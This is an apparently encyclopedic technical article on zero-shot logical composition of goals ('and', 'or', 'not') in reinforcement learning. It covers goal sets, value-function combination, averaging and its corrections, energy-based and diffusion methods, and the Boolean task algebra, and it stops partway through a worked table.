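# Zero-shot composition of goals with and, or and not

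## What it means to combine goals with and, or and not

Zero-shot composition of goals is the ability of an artificial agent to pursue a logical combination of goals it has already learned, with no further training on the combination. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch blue objects and to fetch squares could use this ability to fetch a blue object that is not a square. Researchers mostly study the problem within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One reason for their interest is that there can be too many possible goals to train an agent separately for each. In a world with six objects, there are 64 possible selections of objects to count as success, and with forty objects there are about a trillion.

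In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat two features as characteristic of goals in general, namely that they can be combined and that they steer behaviour. They also warn that the order of the steps matters when combining goals. Suppose a rat has learned one route that takes in a large cheese and a small blue one, and another that takes in the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. Combining the two goals first and then working out a route sends it to all three. Combining good behaviours does not in general produce good behaviour, so it matters a great deal whether a method combines goals or behaviours.

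### Rewards, policies and values

A reinforcement-learning agent is always in some *state*, such as its position in a room and the positions of the objects there. It picks an *action*, such as a step to the left, then enters a new state and receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the agent's aim as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. A policy's *value function* gives this expected sum for each starting state. A second version, usually written Q(s, a), gives the expected sum for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In practice the agent has only learned estimates of these sums, but if the estimates are good, it can act well by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

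Work on logical combination concentrates on tasks that finish. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) considers worlds with *end states*, where the run stops and the agent gets no more reward. It also gives every reward full weight, whereas many other methods discount later rewards. If each step carries a penalty, the total reward of an agent that wanders forever therefore falls without limit, so any policy that finishes has a higher value.

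### Goals as sets of end states

A *goal set* is the set of end states that count as success for a task. For example, suppose an agent is in a room with four objects. It can walk over them freely, and its pick-up action collects the object under it and ends the run. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for collecting a wanted object and −0.1 for collecting an unwanted one.

| Object | Blue? | Square? | Steps away | Total if wanted | Total if unwanted |
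|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | yes | yes | 12 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Blue circle | yes | no | 1 | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Beige square | no | yes | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Beige circle | no | no | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

The scene simplifies a video game in which Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their method (their version also had purple objects). The rewards come from *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026), which used them in a grid of rooms. The distances are invented, and the only object that is both blue and square is much farther away than the others.

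The task "blue" has the goal set {blue square, blue circle}, and its best run collects the blue circle for a total of 1.9. That number contains no information about the blue square, so some methods use an extended value function with a separate entry for every goal. The task "square" has the goal set {blue square, beige square}, and its best run collects the beige square for 1.8.

*And* keeps the objects that belong to both sets, which here is only the blue square, worth 0.8 after the long walk. *Or* keeps the objects that belong to at least one set, which is everything except the beige circle. *Not* keeps the objects outside the set, so "not square" has the goal set {blue circle, beige circle}, and "a blue object that is not a square", written blue ∧ ¬square, has only the blue circle. These operations are intersection, union and complement from elementary set theory. In a plain-language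 account of the 2020 work, Nangue Tasse gives each object in the game a row of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each property, and uses the resulting table to derive a formula for each of the 64 goal sets.

Tasks of this kind correspond one to one with goal sets, and logic on the tasks gives the same answer as set operations on the goal sets. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this for families of tasks that share the same world and step costs, have only two possible end rewards, and differ only in which end states give the higher one. Four objects make 2⁴ = 16 goal sets, including the empty set, which corresponds to a contradictory formula such as blue ∧ ¬blue. In that task every object gives −0.1, so the best the agent can do is end the run quickly by taking the blue circle, for a total of −0.2.

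Taking the intersection (*and*) or union (*or*) of two sets requires only those sets, but taking the complement of a set (*not*) also requires a list of everything that could have been in it. For example, adding a purple circle to the room adds a member to "not square" but doesn't change "blue and square".

Different formulas can have the same goal set. For example, ¬(blue ∨ square) and ¬blue ∧ ¬square both leave only the beige circle. Abel and Ho borrow terms from linguistics, calling a goal's form its *syntax* and its meaning its *semantics*, which for reinforcement learning they take to be a ranking of policies. They give the everyday example of "eat out less" and "cook at home more", which mean roughly the same, though the second is easier to start planning from. The two formulas above can also be used to test an agent. If it fetches the beige circle for one and something else for the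 other, it is responding to the formula's syntax.

Goal sets leave a lot out. "Run the Boston marathon without getting injured", another of Abel and Ho's examples, depends on what happens along the way, so no list of finishing states captures it unless the states include a record of injuries. Rewards have limits too. Abel and Ho summarise a 2021 theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward can express if it depends only on the current situation.

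### Three readings of "not"

The complement of a goal set corresponds to an *exclusion goal*, which is to achieve something other than the named thing. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small grid worlds on instructions of this sort, such as "not wood", meaning "get something different from wood". They define this instruction exactly in temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators such as ◇ ("eventually") and □ ("always") to and, or and not. If p means "the agent is at the wood" and q means "the agent is at some other object", the instruction is ◇(q ∧ ¬p), which means that at some moment the agent is at another object and not at the wood.

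Logically negating "eventually p" gives a different task from the exclusion goal. The formula ¬◇p is equivalent to □¬p, because if p never happens, then p is false at every moment. This makes it a *prohibition* on p for the whole run. An agent that stands still throughout obeys the prohibition but fails the exclusion goal. An agent that walks onto the wood and then onto some iron breaks the prohibition but satisfies ◇(q ∧ ¬p). (León and colleagues subtract reward for touching the wrong object, so their agents have a reason to steer round it, but ◇(q ∧ ¬p) holds whether or not they do.) An observer can confirm an exclusion goal as soon as the agent succeeds once, but can confirm that a prohibition was obeyed only at the end of the run, because the agent could break it at any moment before then.

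The difference is easy to miss in the four-object room because the first pick-up ends the run, so an agent that has just collected a circle can't have collected a square earlier. Without that rule, the complement of a goal set would not guarantee that the agent avoids the goals in that set.

Confusing pursuit with avoidance can produce bad behaviour even without any learning. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) gives an example in Non-Axiomatic Logic, a logic for systems that must reason with limited knowledge and resources. Its users have commonly written "avoid G" as the goal "¬G". In the example, pressing a button while a light is on leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.7, and pressing it in general leads to no hurt with a frequency of 0.9. The system holds the goal "not hurt". Since pressing usually leads to "not hurt", ordinary means-to-end reasoning produces a goal to press, although there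 was never any need to press anything. Because 0.9 is more than 0.7, the system may go on pressing when the light comes on. Xu's remedy is a separate kind of sentence, the anti-goal, for events to avoid. The example is derived from one community's notation and doesn't show how often trained agents make the mistake. But the mistake looks general, because treating "avoid this" as "bring about the absence of this" gives a system a reason to act when it only needs to hold back.

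If "not" meant putting a minus sign in front of every reward, an agent given the task "not square" would never finish. Under these rewards, picking up a square earns −2, picking up a circle earns 0.1, and each step earns 0.1 instead of −0.1. Fetching the blue circle earns 0.2 in total, while pacing up and down earns 0.2 after two steps, 10 after a hundred, and more without limit. Discounting later rewards does not help, because picking up a circle earns 0.1 only once, while a step earns the same 0.1 and lets the agent keep earning more.

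Nangue Tasse and colleagues define *not* in a way that avoids this problem. For each state and action, they add the highest and lowest rewards that any task in the family gives, then subtract the original reward. At an object, the highest and lowest rewards are 2 and −0.1, which sum to 1.9, so an original reward of 2 becomes −0.1 and an original reward of −0.1 becomes 2. For a step, the highest and lowest are both −0.1, so the reward stays −0.1.

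The readings come apart on three simple runs, all in answer to "not square":

| What the agent does | Exclusion goal | Prohibition | Total under reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the blue circle | achieved | obeyed | 0.2 |
| Wanders for 100 steps, picks up nothing | not achieved | obeyed so far | 10 and rising |
| Picks up the beige square | not achieved | broken | −1.8 |

### What "zero-shot" requires

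Zero-shot means performed on a new task with no further training on that task, but researchers emphasize different parts of this definition. León and colleagues require that the agent has never seen the instruction, and they test with objects that were missing from training on negated instructions. Nangue Tasse and colleagues emphasize "no further learning". Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, are stricter. They rule out any adjustment of the network's parameters and also explicit planning, which means searching through possible sequences of states for new behaviour. They argue that both yield policies the agent's learned representation did not already contain.

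The usual definition also bans "substantial computation", but Di Ventura and colleagues point out that nobody has said how much is substantial. For the strict end of the scale, they propose *instant extraction*, which means that the computation needed to obtain a policy for the new task must not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. A method that searches through its stored behaviours fails this standard, though people commonly accept such methods as zero-shot, and the paper does not precisely define the cases in between. It is similarly unclear whether an agent that first turns a logical formula into a plan of subtasks counts as zero-shot.

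The label "zero-shot" also applies no matter how much the new task differs from the old ones. It covers an agent trained on fifteen of the sixteen goal sets in the room and tested on the last, as well as one trained on two and tested on the other fourteen.

An agent can behave correctly on such a test without following the instruction. One that always grabs the nearest object will take the blue circle each time, which is the best possible run for nine of the sixteen goal sets: the eight that contain the blue circle, and the empty one. León and colleagues guard against this with maps that hold two objects, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1. Sometimes the instruction points to the good object and sometimes, deceptively, to the bad one. An agent that follows instructions should do well in the first case and badly in the second. One standard network, trained on six objects, scored 3.82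 on negated instructions that pointed to the good object and 3.81 on deceptive ones, where a random walker scores 1. It had learned to gather reward quickly while ignoring the instruction.

Correct behaviour does not show what computes the combination. In the room, a few lines of ordinary code could take the complement of a goal set and give the agent a single object to fetch. There may also be no operation at all. León and colleagues describe agents that have trained too long on a fixed set of objects and treat "not copper" as a single name for all the training objects except copper. Such an agent behaves correctly with familiar objects but can't interpret the negation with new ones, because it never learned a *not* that it could apply to anything else.

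Methods also differ in where the computation happens. Di Ventura and colleagues separate *compositional* methods, which learn some intermediate quantity and apply a fixed operation to it when the task arrives, from *direct* methods, in which a network takes a description of the task and outputs the values itself. The operation in a compositional method is explicit, and may be a line of code that an engineer wrote, entirely outside the network. In a direct method, any combining must happen inside the network. The network might have an internal goal algebra, with one *not* that works on every goal, or it might have learned many separate answers that happen to agree with the logic on the test tasks.

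## Combining ordinary value functions and policies

The most direct way to combine learned goals is to do arithmetic on the value functions an agent already has. Researchers had an exact method of this kind for *or* about a decade before they had one for *and*, and the room with four objects shows why. The best run for "blue or square" ends at an object that is blue or square, so it is also the best run for at least one of those two goals. Its value is therefore the larger of the two values the agent has already learned, max(1.9, 1.8) = 1.9, regardless of which objects those values came from.

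### Exact disjunction

*Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) proved a result of this kind for a class of control problems with random movement. Part of the motivation was to understand human arm movement. Researchers had long suspected that the brain builds movements from a small set of primitives, but it was unclear how to combine controllers and guarantee that the result was optimal.

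In these problems, a system left alone drifts from a state x to a next state x′ with known probabilities. A controller can replace those probabilities with others, and pays more the further it departs from the drift (the price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). It also pays a running cost q(x) in every state and a final cost f(x) where the run ends. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x. Todorov works with the *desirability* z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is high where the remaining cost is low. The equation for the best controller normally contains a minimum over all possible controls, but in terms of z it becomes

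exp(q(x)) · z(x) = the average of z(x′) under the drift.

This equation is linear, so any weighted sum of its solutions is also a solution. Suppose several problems have the same drift, running cost and end states, and differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on. If a new problem's desirability at the end states is a weighted sum of the old problems' desirabilities, it is the same weighted sum everywhere, so the new problem doesn't have to be solved separately. The new problem's final cost must then be −log(w₁exp(−f₁) + w₂exp(−f₂) + …), which is a soft version of *or* because it is low wherever at least one of the old final costs is low.

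Todorov tried this on a simulated two-joint arm with about 20 million discrete states. A controller made by mixing the solutions for two targets moved the hand to one or the other, depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something disturbed the hand on the way.

The method needs the drift probabilities in advance, as a table with a row and a column for every state, so it is no use to an agent that learns from a screen. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carried the result over to reinforcement learning, and gave a fuller account the next year in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They use *entropy-regularised* learning, in which the agent loses some reward for departing from a reference policy, such as acting at random. A number τ, the temperature, sets the size of this penalty. For two tasks with learned values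 Q₁ and Q₂, the exact value of the combined task is

Q(s, a) = τ log(w₁exp(Q₁(s, a)/τ) + w₂exp(Q₂(s, a)/τ)),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are not negative and sum to 1, and the rewards at the end states combine by the same formula. This is a *soft maximum*. Applied to the numbers 1.9 and 1.8 with equal weights, it gives 1.85 at a temperature of 1, 1.86 at 0.1 and 1.89 at 0.01. As the temperature falls to zero, the penalty disappears, the weights stop mattering, and the formula becomes the plain maximum from the start of this section.

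The proof assumes that the tasks have the same states, actions, deterministic transition dynamics and end states, and that their rewards differ only in the end states. It also assumes that rewards are undiscounted and that the value of a policy that never reaches an end state falls without limit. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) later showed in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* that the weights need not sum to 1, but they still assumed deterministic dynamics and left open whether the result extends to stochastic dynamics.

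That assumption is necessary, at least for the plain maximum. Van Niekerk and colleagues give an example with three actions that lead at random to a red, a purple or a blue state. One task gives a reward of 1 for reaching purple, and the other gives the same reward for reaching blue.

| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of the two values | True value of "purple or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
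| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Action c always succeeds, but it ranks last under the maximum. The argument about the four-object room relied on the agent choosing where its run ends. Here the agent can only choose between gambles, and a gamble that is mediocre for each task separately can be perfect for the two together. Todorov's systems also move at random, but there the controller can set the probability of each next state itself, subject to a penalty.

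Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the method in a video game with six objects, in three colours and two shapes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the right object and −0.1 for each step. For each base task, they trained a separate network on screen images for 1.5 million steps. They then combined the "purple" and "blue" networks by taking the larger of their outputs. With no further training, the agent took the shortest path to a purple or blue object. They report that training one network directly to keep several good options open is hard, because the network tends either to act almost at random or to settle on a single option. Learning the options separately and then combining them was far easier.

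### Why the same trick fails for "and"

Taking the minimum of two ordinary value functions can give the wrong value for *and*, even if taking the maximum works for *or*. In the room, the minimum of 1.9 and 1.8 is 1.8, but the value of going to the blue square is only 0.8. The two higher values come from going to the blue circle and the beige square, and neither object is both blue and square.

No other formula for combining the two learned values can fix this. Suppose someone moves the blue square so that it is twenty steps away. The value of "blue" is still 1.9 and the value of "square" is still 1.8, because the nearest blue object and the nearest square have not moved. But the value of "blue and square" drops from 0.8 to 0. Any function of the two learned values would therefore have to return two different outputs for the same input.

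The error also affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose the blue circle is one step to the agent's left and the beige square two steps to its right, with the blue square off in another direction. An agent that acts on the minimum of the two value functions will move back and forth forever between its starting cell and the next cell to the right, because both cells are close to a blue object and to a square. In either cell, the minimum predicts a reward that the agent can never collect.

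The minimum is still useful as an upper bound. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, define a conjunction as a task that gives the smaller of its parts' two rewards at every step. They prove that its true value is never above the minimum of the parts' values, because no policy can collect more from the smaller of two rewards than from either one. They also show that the maximum is a lower bound for *or*, and that −Q is a lower bound for *not* when *not* means reversing the sign of every reward.

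These bounds hold much more widely than the exact results. Outcomes can be random, rewards can differ anywhere and tasks need not end. However, the gap between the bound and the true value can be large, as it is in the room (1.8 against 0.8). There is also a bound on the other side, but it contains a term that the agent has to learn. Adamczyk and colleagues trained a network on an *or* task in a small grid maze, using the bounds to rule out impossible values. This sped up learning, but it isn't zero-shot composition because the network still trained on the combined task.

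### Averaging, and its correction

In practice, researchers have usually replaced *and* with an average. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) argue in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that robots mostly need *and*, since "move to the target or avoid the obstacle" is rarely a helpful instruction. They define the combined task by the average of the two rewards and estimate its value by averaging the two learned value functions.

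This estimate is never too low, because it assumes that the agent can collect the best return for both tasks at once. Haarnoja and colleagues bound the error, again for entropy-regularised learning. The bound adds up the divergence between the two policies in future states, along the path where they differ most. If both policies spread their probability over many actions, they overlap and the bound is small. If each policy always picks a single action and the two are not identical, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

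Combining policies worked well on a real robot arm. One policy had learned to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block. Haarnoja and colleagues ran each policy and the combination ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time, though it still stacked the blocks in three trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. In a simulated task, they combined a policy that pushes a cylinder to a given horizontal position with one that pushes it to a given vertical position. The combined policies missed the target point by 0.09 to 0.15 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the same points.

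Both tests suit the method, because each goal leaves open exactly what the other specifies and the avoidance policy already had a reward for approaching the block. The method is also not zero-shot in the strict sense used by Di Ventura and colleagues, because Haarnoja and colleagues had to train a new network to pick actions from the averaged values. They did not need new experience to train it.

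When two goals lie in different directions, averaging their values behaves much like taking the minimum. In the corridor between the blue circle and the beige square, the average of the two values is 1.85 in every cell, since each step away from one object is a step towards the other. After the step penalty of 0.1, the estimated value of moving within the corridor is 1.75. The estimated value of picking up either object is only 0.95, the average of 2 and −0.1, so the agent walks back and forth and picks up nothing. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, saw this kind of failure in a small grid world where one task rewarded the left side and the other the right. The averaged policy did not commit to a direction. In the video game, van Niekerk and colleagues found that averaging "blue" and "square" came close to the best policy for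 the blue square, but the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares.

Hunt and colleagues remove the error. They subtract from the average a correction term C, which measures the future disagreement between the two policies, and they prove that

Q(s, a) = bQ₁(s, a) + (1 − b)Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

is exactly the value of the task whose reward is b times the first reward plus (1 − b) times the second. The agent can learn C for every b between 0 and 1 from the experience it gathered on the base tasks, so it has nothing left to learn when the new task arrives. In principle this works for any two tasks, but estimating the correction gets much harder with more than two.

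They tested it on layouts designed to make plain averaging fail. Two places each give a reward of 1 for one task and 0 for the other, while a third gives 0.75 for both. A policy trained on either task alone ignores the third place, but that place has the highest averaged reward, at 0.75 compared with 0.5 for each of the others. In simulations with a point mass, a jointed arm and a four-legged "ant", the corrected agent mostly went to the third place, while the agent using the plain average mostly did not.

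In all these layouts, the place that serves both tasks is also the best place under the averaged reward. That does not always hold. In the four-object room, with the correction working perfectly, the values are:

| Object | Value for "blue" | Value for "square" | Average | True value for "blue and square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blue circle | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.85 | −0.2 |
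| Beige square | −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.75 | −0.3 |
| Beige circle | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The agent fetches the blue circle for 0.85. The correction has stopped it dithering, but it now goes straight to the wrong object. It has solved the task it was given, but an average lets a very good result on one goal make up for failure on the other, whereas *and* requires both goals to be met.

How often this matters depends on distances. If the blue square were eleven steps away instead of twelve, it would be worth 0.9 and the averaging agent would fetch it. Under the true conjunction, fetching it is worthwhile at any distance up to 21 steps. So averaging gives the right answer when the object that meets both conditions is not much farther away than an object that meets only one, which may be why it often looks adequate in tests. A designer could widen the margin by raising the reward for wanted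 objects, but would then be tuning the rewards to the size of the map.

A correction can recover the true conjunction. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends Hunt's result from weighted averages to any function of the rewards, including the minimum. The correction is the optimal value function of another task. The agent can learn it from old experience with relabelled rewards, but it needs a different correction for each way of combining the rewards. The method gives the agent a head start on learning the new task, but it isn't zero-shot if the agent starts learning only when it receives the formula.

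### Weighted sums of features

*Successor features* avoid part of this problem by storing more than one number. The agent describes each step by a list of features φ and records, for each policy it has learned, the expected future sum ψ of each feature. If the reward of a new task is a weighted sum w · φ, the value of an old policy on that task is w · ψ, with no new learning. In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest such value under any of its old policies. This step, called *generalised policy improvement*, guarantees a result at least as good as the best old policy.

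Hunt and colleagues use the rewards of the base tasks as features. No weighted sum of these features can express "blue" *and* "square", because the reward for *and* is the minimum of the two task rewards. The blue square has a reward of 2 in both tasks and should have 2 in the conjunction, so 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 and the weights sum to 1. The blue circle and the beige square should each have a reward of −0.1, which gives 2w₁ − 0.1w₂ = −0.1 and −0.1w₁ + 2w₂ = −0.1. Adding these two equations gives 1.9(w₁ + w₂) = −0.2, which is impossible if the weights sum to 1.

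A separate feature for each object would fix the description, since the agent could then put all the weight on the blue square. But the agent might still not fetch that square. Its old policies for "blue" and "square" go to the blue circle and the beige square. These policies are worth −0.2 and −0.3 for the conjunction, and the improvement step can only choose between them, so the agent picks the blue circle. To do better, it needs a stored policy that goes to the blue square, and neither base task gave it a reason to learn one. Hunt and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the method does well when the best policy for the new task resembles one of the old ones.

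### Policies as energies

Another family of methods combines policies, or whole plans, as probability distributions. In entropy-regularised learning, this is closely related to combining value functions, because the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Haarnoja and colleagues treat Q as a negative energy, as in physics, where likely states have low energy. Adding two energies multiplies the probabilities, which favours actions that are reasonably likely under both policies. Mixing the probabilities keeps the actions that are most likely under either policy. Subtracting one energy from another divides the probabilities.

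Here is an invented example with three actions:

| Action | Policy A | Policy B | A and B (multiply) | A or B (mix equally) | A and not B (divide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Ahead | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Multiplying makes the compromise the most likely action, although neither policy prefers it. This is what helps when a compromise achieves both goals, as with the Lego blocks. When it achieves neither, multiplying the policies step by step fails exactly as averaging does, because it is the same calculation. (Averaging the Q-values rather than adding them only makes the resulting distribution flatter.)

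Mixing policies in fixed proportions also has a weakness. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two targets may wander between them. Todorov's exact solution also mixes controllers, but in proportions that depend on the state. Each controller's share is its weighted desirability divided by the total, so as the hand approaches one target, that target's controller takes over.

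Division is the least reliable of the three. With a finite set of actions, it always gives a valid distribution as long as no probability is zero. With a continuous quantity such as the force on a joint, it may not. Suppose policy A has the density exp(−x²/2), up to a constant, and policy B has the narrower density exp(−x²). Dividing A by B gives exp(x²/2), which grows without limit as x moves away from zero. The area under it is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. The same happens if an agent divides 1 by B, which is the most literal reading of "not B". Limiting the force or dividing by a smaller power of B can restore a valid distribution.

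Even a valid quotient is not the complement of a goal set. Dividing by the policy for "square" favours the actions that are worst for fetching a square. An agent standing on a circle therefore picks it up, which is correct, but an agent on an empty cell walks away from the nearest square, whether or not there is a circle in that direction. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who credit earlier work with the notions of conjunction and disjunction, added *not* and were the first to treat it exactly.

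Multiplication works better on whole runs than on single steps. Suppose one model spreads its probability over every run that ends with a blue object, and another over every run that ends with a square. Only runs to the blue square have a positive probability under both, so the product is positive only for those runs, however far away the blue square is. But if the models were trained only on the best run for each task, the first gives probability only to the trip to the blue circle and the second only to the trip to the beige square, so their product is zero everywhere. An agent that will have to combine goals should therefore also learn inefficient ways of reaching each one.

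Diffusion planners use this idea. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until it reaches a plausible image or sequence of states. Each step follows the slope of the log-probability, and when probabilities multiply, these slopes add. The method came from image generation, where Du and colleagues used all three operations to combine energy-based models in 2020, and Liu and colleagues used *and* and *not* to combine diffusion models in 2022. Ajay and colleagues applied the method to behaviour in 2022 with the Decision Diffuser. Each of its training examples has one constraint or one skill, but at test time it can produce plans that satisfy several constraints together.

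Adding the slopes is not exact either, because multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. Suppose one model's plans end at position 0 or 10, and another's at 0 or 20, with equal chances. Only 0 satisfies both. Under heavy noise, the two distributions become broad humps centred on 5 and 10, and their product peaks near 7.5. The first denoising steps therefore move towards a position where neither model's plans end, and later steps may not recover. In 2023, Du and colleagues traced failures in combined image generation to this sampling procedure. They reduced the failures by adding correction steps at each level of noise, which required more computation for every sample.

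## The Boolean task algebra

Ordinary value functions cannot be combined with *and*, because each one describes only the best goal for its own task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues solved this in 2020 by having the agent learn a separate value for every goal, including goals it has no reason to pursue in the current task. They proved that, for a certain family of tasks, short formulas for *and*, *or* and *not* then give exactly the right values for any combination of tasks, with no further learning.

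A *Boolean algebra* is a collection of things with three operations that obey the same laws as the intersection, union and complement of sets. Statements that are either true or false also form one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that the tasks in their family form a Boolean algebra, and that the agent's new value functions form another. They also show that a *homomorphism* links the two, which means that combining two tasks and then learning the result from scratch gives the same values as learning the two tasks and then combining their values. An agent that has learned the two tasks therefore doesn't have to learn their combination.

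### Which tasks qualify

The tasks must meet the same conditions as in van Niekerk and colleagues' result for *or*. They must share their states, actions, end states and deterministic dynamics, and their rewards may differ only at the end states. The value of a policy that never reaches an end state must fall without limit.

All tasks share the same end states, so picking up a beige circle ends the run even if the task is "blue", and the agent cannot then pick up a blue object instead.

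The full set of Boolean laws also requires every end state to give one of two rewards, a high one for wanted goals and a low one for unwanted goals. In the four-object room these are 2 and −0.1. The family of tasks then runs from the *universal task*, in which every goal is wanted, to the *empty task*, in which none is. At each end state, "A or B" gives the larger of the two tasks' rewards and "A and B" gives the smaller. "Not A", as before, gives the high reward plus the low reward minus A's reward.

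The Boolean laws can fail if tasks use more than two rewards. Suppose the room also contains a turquoise object, and the task "blue" gives 0.95 for it, halfway between 2 and −0.1. "Not blue" then gives 2 − 0.1 − 0.95 = 0.95. "Blue or not blue" should be the universal task, but it gives 0.95 for the turquoise object instead of 2. "Blue and not blue" should be the empty task, but it gives 0.95 instead of −0.1, so an agent given this task may fetch the turquoise object. If the only rewards are 2 and −0.1, no object can be halfway, and both laws hold.

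Nangue Tasse and colleagues need the condition only for these laws. Their formulas for combining values are also exact for graded rewards. The agent would still get the best possible total reward for "blue and not blue", even though the task no longer means what it would in logic.

### A value for every goal

The first step is to add a goal g to the reward function. If N is a large negative number, the *extended reward* is

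r̄(s, g, a) = N, if s is an end state other than g,

r̄(s, g, a) = r(s, a), otherwise.

An agent aiming for g therefore gets the task's usual rewards along the way and at g, but receives a large penalty if it ends the run anywhere else. The *extended value function* Q̄(s, g, a) is the highest total of these rewards that the agent can obtain after taking action a in state s while aiming for g.

The penalty keeps the entries separate. Without it, the best run for the blue square's entry in the task "blue" would still end at the blue circle for 1.9, so the entry would be 1.9 wherever the blue square was. With the penalty, stopping at the blue circle scores very badly, so the agent does best by walking the twelve steps to the blue square for 0.8.

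The required penalty N depends on the size of the world. Nangue Tasse and colleagues require N to be no higher than the smaller of two numbers, the lowest reward and (lowest reward − highest reward) × D, where D is the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. If D is 20 in the room, N can be at most −2.1 × 20 = −42. A fixed small penalty would not work, because the trip to a distant unwanted goal itself accumulates negative reward. In the empty task, the trip to the blue square totals −1.3. If N were only −0.1, an agent aiming for the blue square could stop at the blue circle for a total of −0.2, and the entry would no longer describe a route to the blue square. In practice, they suggest setting N to the lowest number that can be stored in the format used for the values.

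The agent loses nothing by learning the longer list, because the ordinary value is simply its highest entry:

Q(s, a) = the maximum of Q̄(s, g, a) over all goals g.

To act, the agent finds the goal with the highest entry and takes the action that leads towards it. This is generalised policy improvement, described earlier for successor features, with one stored policy for each goal.

In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling had already trained agents to reach every possible goal, using values that measured the distance to each one. An extended value also includes the reward that the current task gives on arrival. In the task "blue", the entry for the blue square is −1.2 for the walk plus 2 for reaching a wanted object, and the entry for the beige square is −0.2 for the walk plus −0.1 for reaching an unwanted one.

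### The formulas and why they are exact

Write Q̄_A and Q̄_B for the extended values of two tasks, Q̄_U for those of the universal task and Q̄_∅ for those of the empty task. For every state, goal and action, the combined values are

or: Q̄_A∨B = max(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

and: Q̄_A∧B = min(Q̄_A, Q̄_B)

not: Q̄_¬A = Q̄_U + Q̄_∅ − Q̄_A.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these are the optimal extended values of the combined tasks. Each result is itself an extended value function, so the agent can put it back into the formulas and evaluate an expression of any length.

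The proof depends on one fact, which is that the best route to a given goal is the same in every task. Suppose the agent is aiming for the beige square. The steps cost the same in "blue" as in "square", and so does ending the run at some other object. The two tasks differ only in the reward for the beige square itself, and the agent receives that reward once, on arrival, whichever way it came. The reward therefore can't make one route better than another. (The size of the penalty ensures that the best policy really does go to the beige square, as long as there is a way to get there.)

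An extended value is therefore the sum of a part that depends on the route and a part that depends on the task:

Q̄_A(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r_A(g).

Here G is the total reward on the way to g, which is the same for all tasks, and r_A(g) is the reward that task A gives for g. For *or*, this leads to

max(G + r_A, G + r_B) = G + max(r_A, r_B),

and the right-hand side is the extended value of the task that gives the larger of the two rewards. The argument for *and* is the same with the minimum. For *not*,

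(G + r_U) + (G + r_∅) − (G + r_A) = G + (r_U + r_∅ − r_A).

This is why the formula for *not* has three terms. Two of them add the penalty for walking the route and the third subtracts it, so the penalty still counts exactly once. Only putting a minus sign in front of Q̄_A would turn the penalty into a reward, which is why the agent with reversed rewards paced up and down forever.

The formula for *and* uses the same minimum that failed with ordinary value functions, but applies it before choosing the best goal. With extended values, the agent takes the smaller of the two entries for each goal, then picks the goal with the largest result. An ordinary value function keeps only the value of the best goal for its own task, so the minimum may compare trips to two different objects. The order doesn't matter for *or*, because taking the maximum over goals and then tasks gives the same result as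 taking it over tasks and then goals. This is why van Niekerk and colleagues could combine ordinary value functions with *or*.

### The four-object room

The table below shows the formulas applied to the room. Each row is a task, and each number is the best total the agent can get by going to that object.

| Task | Blue square | Blue circle | Beige square | Beige circle | Object fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
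| Universal | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Blue circle |
| Empty | −1.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | Blue circle |
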